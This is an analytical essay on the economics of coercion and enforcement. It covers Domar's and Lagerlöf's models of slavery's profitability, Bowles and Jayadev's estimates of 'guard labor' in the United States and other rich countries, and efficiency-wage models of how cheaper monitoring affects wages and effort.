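# Enforcement Costs and Guard Labor: How Cheaper Coercion Changes the Incentive to Coerce

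## What coercion costs, and when it pays

Coercion means getting someone to accept terms by making refusal worse for them, through force or the threat of it. Employers have used it to get work done, and rulers to get obedience. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) argue that most labor transactions were coercive for most of human history. They cite slavery in ancient Greece, Egypt and Rome and later on the plantations of the Americas, and serfdom across most of rural Europe until the nineteenth century. When they wrote, the United Nations' labor agency estimated that over 12.3 million people worldwide were still in forced labor, about two thirds of them working for private employers in farming, mining, domestic service and similar trades.

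Coercion costs money because guards must be fed and paid to watch people, punish those who disobey and chase those who run, while producing nothing themselves. An employer who finds this too expensive will offer wages instead, and a ruler may settle for less obedience. Economists and historians have therefore asked what happens when a wall, a register of names or a camera makes coercion cheaper.

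### Making refusal worse

A person's outside option is what he gets by refusing or leaving. A farmhand who can leave and clear his own plot has a good outside option, so an employer who wants to keep him must make staying at least as attractive as leaving. The employer can do this by paying more or by making it more painful to leave.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky model the second method as a subtraction. A worker who refuses the employer's offer gets ū − g, where ū is what he would have if the employer left him alone and g is the harm the employer can do him before he gets away. If ū is worth 100 a week and the employer can credibly do 60 worth of harm, the worker will take any offer better than 40. The employer may never have to carry out the threat, but he must pay in advance for the means to do so, or nobody will believe him. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call these means "guns", a label that also covers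 guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and hired strikebreakers.

By this definition, a low wage is not in itself coercion. An employer who offers little to someone with no other prospects takes advantage of a bad outside option but does not make it worse. The legal definition makes a similar distinction. The International Labour Organization's Forced Labour Convention of 1930 defined forced labor as work exacted "under the menace of any penalty" from a person who has not volunteered for it.

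Coercion is easily confused with monitoring and punishment. Monitoring is observing what people do. A shopkeeper who watches the till and can do no worse than dismiss a thief is only monitoring, because dismissal leaves the thief's outside option unchanged. Punishment is the harm that follows disobedience. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish it from coercion as they define it, because the threat g affects a worker who is deciding whether to accept the job, while punishment falls on one who has accepted and then produced too little.

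### Four kinds of enforcement cost

Enforcement cost is everything a coercer spends on detecting disobedience, punishing it, preventing escape, and paying and controlling the enforcers.

Detection costs less where one overseer can see a whole gang at work in a field than where workers are scattered. Employers have often reorganized work to reduce this cost. Naidu (2019), in lecture slides on power in labor markets, revives the economist Stephen Marglin's argument that the factory both raised productivity and moved income from independent producers to factory owners, partly because gathering workers in one place made them easier to monitor. Naidu sees the same thing in online platforms for nannies and delivery workers, where customers do the monitoring by leaving feedback.

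Punishment requires jailers and jails, and the coercer loses the labor of anyone locked up or too badly hurt to work. The coercer also has to pay for walls and patrols to prevent escape, and still loses the people who get away. The costs of escape depend a good deal on geography. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, suggests that slave lumbering, which paid well in the American South, would have been harder to run in the North, which was more densely settled, lacked impenetrable swamps and was close to the Canadian border. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, found in data for 1860 that where free and enslaved people lived, and what they earned, correlated strongly with ease of escape. Location and earnings also correlated with disease and land productivity, so the data are consistent with escape costs having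 shaped slavery but don't show how much of the pattern those costs explain.

The fourth cost is the enforcers themselves, whom the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev count as part of "guard labor." Guards must eat, and they may desert, take bribes or turn on the person who pays them. Lagerlöf (2006), in *Slavery and other property rights*, handles this by assuming that the guards are slaves too and need guards of their own. If one guard can watch four people, then 100 workers need 25 guards, those 25 need about 6 more, and so on, for a total of 33. If one guard can watch eight, the total drops to 14. Doubling the number of people each guard can watch therefore cuts the number of guards by more than half, because there are also fewer guards to watch.

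A technology may lower one of these costs without lowering the others. Customer ratings show a platform which delivery worker is late, but they don't stop him from leaving for a rival or dealing with the customer directly. Naidu notes that firms use separate tools to prevent that, such as non-compete clauses and bans on direct contracting. A fence prevents escape but doesn't show how hard anyone inside is working. A camera may identify a disobedient soldier, but someone still has to arrest him.

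### The break-even rule

The standard comparison between force and wages comes from the economist Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). Domar wanted to know why Russian peasants who were free before 1550 were serfs a hundred years later. He argued that because Russia had plenty of land and few people to work it, landowners competed for peasants and bid wages up to nearly the full value of what a peasant could produce, which left almost nothing for the landowner. The state needed a class of landed servitors to fill its armies, so it abolished the peasants' right to move. This ended the competition, and the landowner could keep most of what a peasant produced above subsistence.

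To put this in symbols, let a free worker produce Pf and cost Wf in wages, and let a coerced worker produce Ps and cost Ws. The owner earns Pf − Wf from the first and Ps − Ws from the second. He does better by using force when

Ps − Ws > Pf − Wf.

If a coerced worker and a free worker produce the same amount, output cancels out and the condition becomes Ws < Wf, so coercion is profitable when subsistence plus enforcement cost is less than the free wage. Domar mentions enforcement only in a note, where he assumes that Ws already includes indirect costs such as medical expenses and extra supervision.

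An invented example shows how the parts add up. A free worker costs 100 a week. A coerced worker costs 40 in subsistence, and the employer loses a further 35 per worker to escape and resistance. A guard earns 120 and can watch four workers, or eight if the employer buys him some device that doubles his reach. (The price of the device is left out.)

| Weekly cost per worker | Free | Coerced, 4 per guard | Coerced, 8 per guard |
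|---|---|---|---|
| Wage or subsistence | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Escape and resistance | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Share of one guard's pay | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 105 | 90 |

Force is more expensive than hiring when each guard watches four workers, but cheaper when each watches eight. It is already cheaper at five, where the guard costs 24 per worker and the total cost of force is 99 per worker. An employer near the break-even point may therefore switch from hiring to force after a small improvement in surveillance, while one far from it will not switch even after a large improvement.

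Even if a single guard could watch a thousand workers, subsistence and escape losses would still come to 75, so no improvement in guarding would make force worthwhile in a country where free workers cost 70. Domar similarly concluded that once population growth has pushed wages down to subsistence, owning people becomes pointless, because a free worker costs little more than a slave and is less trouble. Guards are only one of the costs in the table. An employer who kept four workers per guard but cut escape losses from 35 to 25, say with a better fence, would bring the total down to 95 and would also prefer force.

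Lagerlöf's version of the rule explicitly includes guards. If each slave needs γ guards and everyone lives on a subsistence ration c, then S slaves cost (1 + γ)cS. This helps explain why slavery was rare among hunter-gatherers even though they had more land per person than anyone, a puzzle that Domar's argument leaves open. In Lagerlöf's model, a society where people are very scarce can't spare any of them to stand guard, while one where they are very plentiful has cheap free labor that needs no guards. Slavery is most profitable in between, on productive land with a middling population. This fits the ethnographic data he uses, in which slavery is most common among societies that farmed with metal tools but had no plow. However, that is a broad correlation across societies that differed in many other ways, and it doesn't test the cost of guards directly.

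His model also implies that if half of all output is the return to land, slavery earns the owners less than hiring workers does once each slave needs three or more guards, however fertile the soil. This limit is so high because guards in his model receive the same rations as slaves. In the example above, a guard costs three times a worker's subsistence, and coercion stops being profitable at one guard for every four workers.

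### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that free and coerced workers produce the same amount, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Suppose that in the eight-per-guard case a free worker produces 150 a week and a coerced one 130. Using force saves the employer 10 in costs but loses him 20 in output, so hiring free workers is more profitable. Coerced workers can also produce more than free ones, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model coercion raises effort. Fenoaltea argues that much depends on the task, because pain and close supervision can make people work hard but are poor at making them work carefully. He cites the mines of colonial Potosí, in the Andes, where unfree workers carried and ground the ore while the skilled pick-men at the seam were all free. Resentful workers can also damage property. Fenoaltea estimates that an American slave in 1860 worked with about $200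 of property open to malicious damage, roughly a quarter of the market price of an average slave, whereas in Roman vineyards the vines and other improvements alone were worth about as much as the slave who tended them.

Law affects the cost of worsening someone's outside option by a given amount, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call the cost of coercion (η). They say it depends mainly on institutions, regulations and technology, and give the legality of slavery as an example. A court that frees anyone who reaches it may therefore matter more than a device that halves the cost of guarding. However, governments have not always restricted themselves as tightly as they restrict employers. The 1930 convention let them keep using forced labor for public purposes during a transitional period, as an exceptional measure.

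Moral limits on coercion are harder to price. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the economic historian David Eltis has argued that enslaving other Europeans and shipping them to the New World would have been far cheaper than buying and transporting Africans. Europeans never did this on a comparable scale. Traders did sell Irish people in the Caribbean, but as indentured servants whose terms rarely exceeded ten years. If Eltis is right about the prices, something other than cost determined who could be enslaved.

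The example treats resistance as a fixed loss of 35, but the people being coerced can affect the size of that loss. The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery* summarizes a study by the historian David Richardson, who used records of more than 27,000 slaving voyages and counted 392 revolts on board between about 1650 and 1860. The revolts rarely succeeded, but they were frequent enough that traders took precautions, including doubling their crews, which made each crossing more expensive. Richardson estimates that resistance kept about a million people from being shipped, against the 11 million or more whom traders did embark. The estimate is rough because nobody can observe the trade that would have happened without revolts, but it is a rare attempt to measure how much enforcement costs limited coercion. In *Shipboard Revolts, African Authority, and the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (2004), he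 adds that revolts varied a great deal with the region the captives came from, and that failures of management on the ships can't explain the variation, so the same crew could face different costs depending on whom it held.

Finally, the rule assumes that the person who gains from force also pays for it, but often someone else does. Lagerlöf mentions the slave patrols of the American South, which drafted white men to chase runaways. Socialized enforcement of this kind benefits private owners at public expense. In the four-per-guard case, an employer whose guards are on the public payroll faces a cost of 75 and will choose force, although the full cost is still 105 and hiring would be cheaper for society as a whole.

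### Prices and dependence

The break-even rule addresses whether cheaper enforcement makes force more attractive than wages. A separate question is whether it frees those who command from depending on the people who enforce their commands. If each guard can control four coerced workers, a thousand workers require 250 guards. If each can control eight, they require only 125. The employer saves money and has 125 fewer guards who could let the workers go or join them.

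Either effect can occur without the other. If unemployment drives a guard's pay from 120 down to 60, the cost of a coerced worker falls to 90 and coercion becomes cheaper than hiring free workers. But the employer still needs 250 guards, and the lower pay gives them less reason to be loyal. If a machine instead replaces the guards and costs 30 per worker, the same as guards paid 120, the total stays at 105, and an employer who cares only about profit will go on hiring free workers. A ruler who is afraid of his own guards might buy the machine anyway, though he would still depend on whoever maintains it.

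## Guard labor: who is counted and how many there are

Economists can seldom observe the cost of coercion, but they can count the people who do enforcement work. In *Guard Labor*, Bowles and Jayadev (2004) made such a count for the United States and compared it with other rich countries. They estimated that supervisors, guards, police, soldiers, prisoners and the unemployed together equaled 6.0 percent of the American labor force in 1890 and 26.1 percent in 2002. Much of the argument about these figures is over which groups should be counted.

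### Power as the ability to punish

Bowles and Jayadev use a definition of power that Bowles had earlier developed with the economist Herbert Gintis. A has power over B if A can change what B does, to A's own benefit, by punishing B or threatening to, while B can't do the same to A. An employer who can threaten to fire a clerk has power over her if she fears losing her job and her threat to quit wouldn't worry him. The political scientist Robert Dahl had used a looser definition, under which A has power over B if A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do, so a customer who buys a loaf has power over the baker. Bowles and Gintis's definition excludes such cases because it requires a threat of punishment.

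Power in this sense is broader than coercion because it includes the threat of dismissal, which doesn't change a worker's outside option. Dismissal is still a punishment if the job carries an employment rent, the amount by which having the job is worth more to the worker than losing it. Many of the supervisors counted as guard labor can threaten nothing worse than dismissal, so guard labor can increase without an increase in coercion.

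Bowles and Jayadev separate guard labor from productive work using a distinction the economist Vilfredo Pareto drew in 1905 between producing goods and appropriating goods that others have produced. They add the work of preventing appropriation to the second category. This puts a night watchman in the same category as a burglar, although they include the burglar in their count only once he is in prison. They call this work "unproductive" in the classical economists' sense, but they don't mean that it is unnecessary, since a warehouse may need a watchman to prevent theft.

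Their list has five groups, of which supervisors are the largest. The second is private guards, police, and court and prison staff. The third is the military, including civilian employees of the Department of Defense and workers who make military equipment. The last two are prisoners and the unemployed, including people who have given up looking for work.

### Why prisoners and the unemployed are on the list

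Prisoners and the unemployed don't guard anyone. Bowles and Jayadev include them because of a model in which their presence makes other people obey.

In the model an employer can't write effort into a contract. He sets a wage, hires monitors, and dismisses some of the workers who seem to be slacking. A worker who tries a little harder finds the work more unpleasant but is less likely to lose the job. He stops adding effort when

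u_e = t_e (v − z).

Here u_e is the change in his well-being from a little more effort, and t_e is the change in his chance of dismissal. Both are negative. The value of keeping the job is v and the value of losing it is z, so v − z is the employment rent. When unemployment is high, a dismissed worker waits longer for his next job, which lowers z. He then works harder under the same threat of dismissal. Prisons deter theft in a similar way.

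The model also has a government that acts on behalf of owners. It chooses the level of employment h and a tax τ on profits, which pays for police, prisons and defense. The owners' wealth then grows at the rate

k = (1 − τ)π(h) − δ(h, τ),

where π is the profit rate before tax and δ is the share of wealth that owners lose to theft or confiscation in each period. A higher tax takes profit away but buys protection. Near full employment, hiring more people reduces profits, because workers who have little fear of unemployment need more pay or more watching to work as hard. It also reduces theft. A government that wants k to be as high as possible therefore accepts somewhat more employment than would maximize pre-tax profits, and it raises the tax until another dollar of tax saves only a dollar of property. Some people are still out of work or in prison at that point. Bowles and Jayadev count them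 because their numbers follow from the government's choice.

No government needs to have reasoned this way, and unemployment has causes unrelated to discipline. Bowles and Jayadev measured each year at a peak of the business cycle to keep recessions out of the series, and for 2002 they used the unemployment rate of 2000. The economist Arnold Kling (Econlib, 2007) notes that in a later article they counted only unemployment above a "frictional" level, which leaves out people who are between jobs.

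If unemployment does discipline workers, the output that the unemployed could have produced is one of the costs of enforcement, so an estimate of those costs should include them. It should also include prisoners. Neither group belongs in a count of the people a coercer depends on. A ruler is in trouble if his police refuse orders, but he doesn't need anything from the unemployed.

### The American figures

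The table gives the estimates as percentages of the labor force. The last two columns are sums and differences of the published figures.

| Year | All guard labor | Unemployed | Supervisors | Guards, military and prisoners | All except the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 1929 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 1948 | 18.9 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 14.2 |
| 1966 | 20.9 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 16.4 |
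| 1979 | 23.4 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| 1989 | 24.9 | 6.3 | 13.2 | 5.4 | 18.6 |
| 2002 | 26.1 | 4.8 | 15.7 | 5.6 | 21.3 |

Unemployment was about the same at the start and end of the period, so leaving it out makes the proportional growth larger. The total rose a little more than fourfold with the unemployed included and almost twelvefold without them. Supervisors account for about three quarters of the increase.

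Guards, soldiers and prisoners together made up a smaller share in 2002 than in 1966 because the military share fell from 5.4 percent to 1.5 percent. Over the same years, the share of police, private guards, court and prison staff and prisoners rose from about 1.1 percent to 4.1 percent. Private employers paid 47 percent of the guards in 2002, up from 28 percent in 1890, and taxpayers paid the rest.

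### The jump in supervisors after 1929

According to these figures, the share of supervisors grew sevenfold between 1929 and 1948 and then hardly changed for eighteen years. This is strange, and Bowles and Jayadev changed their source between 1929 and 1948. For 1948 to 1989, they used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which describes over a thousand jobs, and picked out those whose holders deal mainly with people and supervise them. For the years before the Second World War, and again for 2002, they used the Census category of managers and administrators.

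They defend this by pointing out that the two sources nearly agree where they can compare them. In 1979 the *Dictionary* gives 11.7 percent and the Census 11.2 percent. If the gap was always that small, the change of source explains almost none of the 8.4-point jump. But the sources may not have agreed in 1929, when Census officials may have defined "managers" more narrowly. Applying both methods to a single year close to the break would settle this. Without that check, the change of source could explain much of the jump or very little, which weakens the claim that guard labor has quadrupled since 1890.

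The source changes again between 1989 and 2002. Supervisors' share rose 2.5 percentage points in those years, more than the total, which rose 1.2. The trend from 1948 to 1989 is more reliable because those figures come from one source. Guard labor rose from 18.9 to 24.9 percent over that period, and supervisors accounted for 3.4 of the 6 points.

The number of supervisors also depends on how they are defined. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright surveyed workers about their authority over others. In his American data for 1980, 19.7 percent of the labor force had more than one subordinate and decided what those subordinates did, with what tools or how fast. A smaller group, 15.4 percent, could affect the pay, promotion or dismissal of more than one subordinate, and 10.6 percent had both kinds of authority. Using the highest of these figures for 1979 would raise the guard labor total from 23.4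 to 31.4 percent, and using the lowest would reduce it to 22.3 percent.

Bowles and Jayadev are reassured that several of these measures come out close to 11.7 percent, but measures with similar totals can count different people. About 15 percent of managers in Wright's data report no supervisory authority, while more than half of professionals and technicians report some, as do two fifths of craft workers. Using the number of managers to estimate the number of supervisors therefore includes some people who don't supervise and omits others who do, and these errors partly cancel.

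Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, avoid the pre-war problem by starting in 1950. They define guard labor as occupations devoted to "labor extraction", meaning getting work out of other people. On that definition, it grew from 19.5 percent of the labor force in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017. They count only people with jobs, so the closest comparison is with the last column of the table, which shows 14.2 percent in 1948 and 21.3 percent in 2002. Petach and Wilson's figures are several percentage points higher, but the two series rise at a similar pace, roughly 0.15 points a year in theirs and 0.13 in the table. The post-war growth therefore doesn't depend on Bowles and Jayadev's list, though the level clearly does.

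### Guard labor and inequality

Bowles and Jayadev also compared 18 rich countries around 2002. Guard labor ranged from about a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to over a fifth in Britain and the United States. The share was low in the Nordic countries. It was high in English-speaking countries mainly because they had many supervisors, and in Spain and Greece because of high unemployment. Supervisors made up 4.4 percent of the labor force in Sweden, about a third of the American share. There was also a gap within occupations. In Wright's surveys, 39.2 percent of American craft workers had authority over others, compared with 9.7 percent in Sweden.

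This comparison uses a different measure from the American series. Bowles and Jayadev left out police and private guards because data on them were not available for every country. For supervisors they used an international job category, "legislators, senior officials and managers", and the American figure came from a different survey than the others. Some of the differences between countries could come from how readily each one gives workers the title of manager.

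Differences in what countries produce probably don't explain much of the variation between them, at least in the one case Bowles and Jayadev could check. In surveys of 626 manufacturing firms in five African countries, they found that Zambian firms had two and a half times as many supervisors per employee as Ghanaian firms, after adjusting for industry.

Their most striking result is a correlation of 0.91 between guard labor and income inequality across eight countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the countries lie exactly on a straight line.) They measure inequality by the average Gini coefficient for 1970 to 1990, after taxes and benefits, and compare it with guard labor a decade or more later. They say that adding the other rich countries for which they have figures doesn't change the basic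 result.

In their 2007 article the correlation is only 0.40. Inequality would account for about 83 percent of the variation in guard labor between countries at a correlation of 0.91, but only 16 percent at 0.40. The measures differ, since the 2004 paper counts everyone out of work and the 2007 article leaves out frictional unemployment. The sample is also small, so adding a few countries or recounting one of the components can change the result substantially. Four of the eight countries are English-speaking and three are Nordic, which makes the 0.91 close to a comparison of two groups. Anything else that separates those groups, such as stronger unions or more generous benefits, would correlate with guard labor in much the same way.

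Bowles and Jayadev don't claim that inequality causes guard labor. They say their patterns are enough "to suggest questions, not answers", because nearly everything they measure could be affecting everything else. Inequality may give owners more to protect and employees less reason to cooperate, but heavy supervision may also hold down wages and so widen inequality. Petach and Wilson found evidence that fits the second possibility. In American commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work, a rise in the share of supervisors lowered the wages of the people they supervised. Guard labor was also more common where incomes were more unequal, where fewer workers belonged to unions and where racial animosity was stronger.

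Kufenko and Geloso (2017), in *Inequality and guard labor, or prohibition and guard labor?*, argue that the war on drugs damaged institutions and trust, so employers had to spend more on supervising workers and protecting themselves. They present this as a cause in addition to inequality. If they are right, the American figure is partly due to drug policy and would fall if that policy changed, even if incomes stayed as unequal as before.

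### Do supervisors belong in the count?

Kling's main objection is that supervisors add value. He cites the economic historian Douglass North, who estimated that about half of American output is "transaction processing" and regarded it as useful because it makes property rights work. Kling argues that if supervisors only took what others produced, firms could make more money by supervising less, and workers ought to quit and work for themselves.

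That argument works against a stronger claim than the one Bowles and Jayadev make. In their model, people work harder when someone is watching, so a firm that dismissed its supervisors and changed nothing else would get less work done. Not every worker can become his own boss, either, since that often takes money for tools, land or a truck. Kling does have a point that the model leaves out supervisors who help people work *better*. Bowles and Jayadev concede that foremen also solve technical problems and coordinate work. They also found that rich countries have more supervisors relative to the unemployed than poor countries do, and one explanation they offer is that supervisors in skilled industries spend time on training and problem solving.

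Nobody has measured how supervisors divide their time. If they spent half of it on coordination and training, the 2002 total would fall from 26.1 percent to about 18 percent. Kling also objects, fairly, that the 2007 article introduces guard labor as police, private guards, soldiers "and others", even though supervisors alone make up 60 percent of the 2002 total.

Bowles and Jayadev later published a narrower count that avoids this dispute by leaving out supervisors. According to The Society Pages, they compared the number of protective service workers per 10,000 workers in 16 countries in 2000. The United States had the highest share of these workers and the highest inequality. Within the United States, the more unequal states employed about twice as many security workers as the less unequal ones. Counting managers therefore doesn't fully explain the link with inequality, although these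 figures don't show which influences the other.

### Enforcement that nobody does for a living

A count of occupations leaves out people who enforce rules without being paid for it. Bowles and Jayadev give the example of a loud party, where Americans may be more likely to call the police and the Swiss to call the neighbor. If so, part of the gap in measured guard labor between the two countries reflects who enforces the rules. The same problem affects comparisons over time. Earlier societies relied more on gossip, ostracism and group punishment. As specialists took over enforcement, measured guard labor would have risen even if people were no more tightly controlled than before.

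Some powerful people also need very few guards. After emancipation, merchants in the American South lent to poor farmers on condition that they had already planted cotton, which the merchant could seize if the farmer didn't pay. Food crops would have been worth considerably more to many of these farmers, but the merchant couldn't use those crops as security. The merchant controlled what a farmer grew without posting anyone in the field, and the 1890 figure for guard labor includes neither him nor his clerk.

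The count also leaves out people who make locks, security systems and guns for private use. Bowles and Jayadev wanted to include them but had no data. They do count workers who make military equipment, such as missiles.

### When a camera replaces a guard

Suppose a warehouse has 200 packers and ten supervisors who walk the aisles. The owner installs cameras, keeps two supervisors to watch the screens and lets the other eight go. Guard labor falls from ten to two, although the supervisors can now check on any packer at any moment and the penalty for slacking is the same. If making and maintaining the cameras takes the equivalent of three full-time workers, including them would bring the count to five, still half the original number. Even with better data on camera makers, then, the count would fall although control had not weakened, because guard labor measures how many people an employer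 depends on for enforcement, not how tightly he controls his workers.

Something similar happened in American trucking in the 1980s, when companies fitted trucks with trip recorders that logged speed and idle time. Companies could read the log only after the trip, so they could use it to check on drivers but not to direct trucks along the way. Drivers with recorders slowed down, which saved the company fuel and wear. Companies also took business from drivers who owned their trucks and had needed no monitoring because they paid for their own fuel. More drivers were now closely monitored, yet the recorders added nobody to the count of guard labor, and Bowles and Jayadev acknowledge that their count leaves out the workers who made the recorders.

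The number of guards has not fallen so far. In a later article reposted by (Roughly) Daily, Bowles and Jayadev put private security guards in the United States at over one million, nearly twice as many as in 1980. The Center for American Progress' *Low Standards Hurt Security Officers' Ability To Make Ends Meet* gives 1.2 million for 2023. Private guards now far outnumber the police, according to *Private Security and Public Police*, a paper by legal scholars at Duke and Chicago. Cameras became much cheaper over the same decades, but these totals can't show how many guards employers would have hired otherwise.

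## Paying workers or watching them

Ordinary jobs offer better evidence than guard counts of how cheaper cameras affect the people they record, because researchers can compare people who do the same work with and without a recorder. An employer can at most dismiss a free worker, whereas a worker who cannot quit may also face force. An employer can make a free worker fear dismissal by paying more or watching more closely, and cheaper watching should change the balance between the two.

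### The no-shirking wage

The standard model of this choice comes from Shapiro and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), which tries to explain why wages don't fall until everyone who wants a job has one. If everyone did have one, at the same wage, a worker fired for slacking could start a similar job the next day, so he would have no reason to work. Each employer tries to solve this by paying above the going rate. When they all do so, no job pays better than any other, but labor is more expensive, so employers hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal a punishment.

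In the model, a worker either makes an effort, which he dislikes as much as losing e in pay, or shirks. The employer catches and fires shirkers at a rate of q per year, so if q is 0.5, a shirker lasts two years on average before being caught. Jobs also end for unrelated reasons, such as a family moving away, at rate b. Unemployed people find jobs at rate a, and workers discount the future at rate r.

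Shirking saves the worker e a year. It also costs him, on average, q times R, the employment rent that he loses if the employer fires him. He therefore works if qR is at least e, or

R ≥ e/q.

The rent in turn depends on the wage w. Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short way to calculate it. A worker with a job is better off than an unemployed one by w − e − benefit each year, where the benefit is what the unemployed receive. This advantage doesn't last forever, because the worker may lose the job anyway and the unemployed person may find one. Allowing for both, and for discounting,

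R = (w − e − benefit)/(a + b + r).

Combining the two expressions gives the lowest wage at which nobody shirks:

w = benefit + e + e(a + b + r)/q.

The wage must cover the benefit and the effort cost for someone to accept the job. The last term is a premium the employer pays because he can't see everything the worker does.

Suppose e is 10, the benefit is 20, a is 1 (so people stay unemployed for a year on average), b is 0.2 and r is 0.05.

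| Detection rate q | Average time before the employer catches a shirker | Rent needed | Premium | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 20 | 25 | 55 |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 | 12.5 | 42.5 |
| 2.5 | 5 months | 4 | 5 | 35 |
| 5 | 10 weeks | 2 | 2.5 | 32.5 |

The worker makes the same effort in every row but earns 22.5 less in the last row than in the first. Most of the employer's saving comes from the first increases in the detection rate. Doubling the rate from 0.5 to 1 saves 12.5 per worker, while doubling it from 2.5 to 5 saves only 2.5. An employer who can barely monitor his workers should therefore be willing to pay much more for a camera than one who already monitors them fairly well.

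These figures hold the job-finding rate, a, fixed, which is reasonable if one firm buys cameras but not if they all do. In a steady state, as many people find jobs as lose them, so a = b(1 − u)/u, where u is the unemployment rate. In the example, one person in six is unemployed. When labor becomes cheaper, firms hire more people, and dismissed workers find new jobs sooner. If unemployment fell to 5 percent, a would rise to 3.8 and the premium at a detection rate of 5 would be 8.1 instead of 2.5. Better monitoring still lowers wages in the model, but by less than in the table, and some of the unemployed get jobs. Unemployment can't fall to zero, because the premium grows without limit as u approaches zero.

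An employer could instead make each worker post a bond that he loses if he is caught shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that many workers couldn't afford one, and that the employer could keep the money by falsely accusing a worker of shirking. A court couldn't easily tell who was right. Pay that rises with seniority has the same weakness, since the firm gains by firing people just before the higher pay begins. A firm that cares about its reputation may not cheat its workers, but applicants often don't know how it has treated earlier employees.

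Some workers would lose a lot by being fired even if jobs were plentiful, because they would have to move house or because their skills are useful only to their current employer. Employers can pay these workers a smaller premium. Shapiro and Stiglitz therefore expect the unemployment they describe to matter most in lower-paid, lower-skilled manual work.

### Too much stick

A firm can usually decide how much to spend on monitoring as well as how much to pay. Bowles and Jayadev describe what it will choose if it wants the most effort per dollar. Let E be the effort it gets from an hour of work, w the hourly wage and m the spending on monitoring per hour. The firm sets both so that

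E_w = E_m = E/(w + m),

where E_w and E_m are the extra effort from one more dollar of wages and one more dollar of monitoring. If a dollar of monitoring brought in more effort than a dollar of wages, the firm would move money from pay to supervision. If both brought in more than the average dollar does, it would spend more on each worker and employ fewer of them. A firm that pays 20 an hour, spends 4 on monitoring and gets 48 units of effort is getting 2 units per dollar. It has the balance right if another dollar on either would add 2 more.

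Suppose such a firm moves one dollar from monitoring to the wage. Effort hardly changes, because the last dollar buys the same amount of effort either way, so the firm is no worse off. The worker is a dollar better off, and the supervisor has some time to do something else, which benefits the economy as a whole. But the firm has no reason to make this change, since a dollar costs it the same wherever it goes. Bowles and Jayadev conclude that private employers use "too much stick, not enough carrot", because monitoring uses up labor and equipment while a higher wage only moves money from the owner to the worker.

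Shapiro and Stiglitz also find too much monitoring, at least when output rises in proportion to the number of workers, and they suggest taxing it and returning the money to firms. Their reasoning is less favorable to workers, because in this case firms also employ too many people. Fewer jobs would save on supervision, since more unemployment would deter shirking. When output doesn't rise in proportion to the number of workers, they can't say whether employment is too high or too low. *Moral Hazard and Unemployment in Competitive Equilibrium*, a more general treatment by Rey and Stiglitz, also concludes that the wages firms choose are usually inefficient. All of these results come from models, and nobody has measured the right amount of monitoring in a real economy.

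Cheaper equipment reduces the waste that Bowles and Jayadev object to. If a camera costing 50 cents an hour does the work of a supervisor costing 4 dollars, it frees resources worth 3.50 dollars an hour for other uses. But the firm may also use the camera to raise the detection rate and cut the wage premium, so workers can lose even when enforcement becomes less wasteful.

### When closer watching raises effort

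In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, a worker either works or doesn't, so closer monitoring only lets an employer pay less. In most jobs, it can also let an employer make people work harder. Skott and Guy (2007) allow for this in *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*. They argue that information technology has let firms watch low-paid workers more closely, which reduces those workers' power even if their skills stay the same. Before the 1980s, for example, a trucking company had only a vague idea of where its drivers were. Satellite tracking later let the company find and remove slack in their schedules.

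Economists more often explain the rise in American wage inequality from the late 1970s to the early 1990s by skill-biased technological change: computers made skilled workers more productive. Skott and Guy show that better monitoring of less skilled workers would also have widened the wage gap. It would have made low-paid work more intense as well, and they cite evidence that such work did become more intense.

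The model has two groups of workers who differ only in how closely the firm can observe them. Better monitoring means that a worker's chance of keeping his job depends more on his effort. With the functions used in the model, the wage is always 1.25 times what a dismissed worker can expect to live on, so monitoring doesn't lower it directly. Monitoring makes the more closely watched group work harder, and their wage then changes because firms have more of their labor to use. The size and direction of the change depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one group's work can replace the other's. The table shows what happens when monitoring of one group becomes ten times as sensitive while monitoring of the other stays the same.

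| Case | Effort, watched group | Wage, watched group | Unemployment, watched group | Wage, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.45 | 4.45 | 21% | 4.45 |
| After, elasticity 1 | 0.72 | 5.73 | 18% | 5.90 |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.63 | 19% | 6.73 |
| After, elasticity 0.09 | 0.61 | 2.55 | 25% | 8.11 |

The watched group works harder in every case. They are better off when substitution is fairly easy, even after allowing for the extra effort, but much worse off when it is very hard. For example, if a camera makes a restaurant's dishwashers work faster but there are no more cooks than before, the extra clean plates aren't worth much, and the restaurant needs fewer dishwashers.

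Skott and Guy think substitution is hard in practice, because studies of workers with different skills have found low elasticities. But they know of no estimates for groups that differ in power, and they chose the model's other numbers because they seemed plausible. They claim only that the effect could be large enough to matter.

### Recorders in trucks

American trucking in the 1980s and 1990s was an early test of the previous section's suggestion that owning the truck was a substitute for monitoring. If it was, driver ownership should have been most common on long trips, where drivers are hardest to watch, and on-board recorders should have reduced it most there. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, Baker and Hubbard (2000) found that these computers did reduce driver ownership, especially on long hauls and on hauls that needed specialized trailers. In the published version, they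 add that driver ownership was more common on long hauls to begin with.

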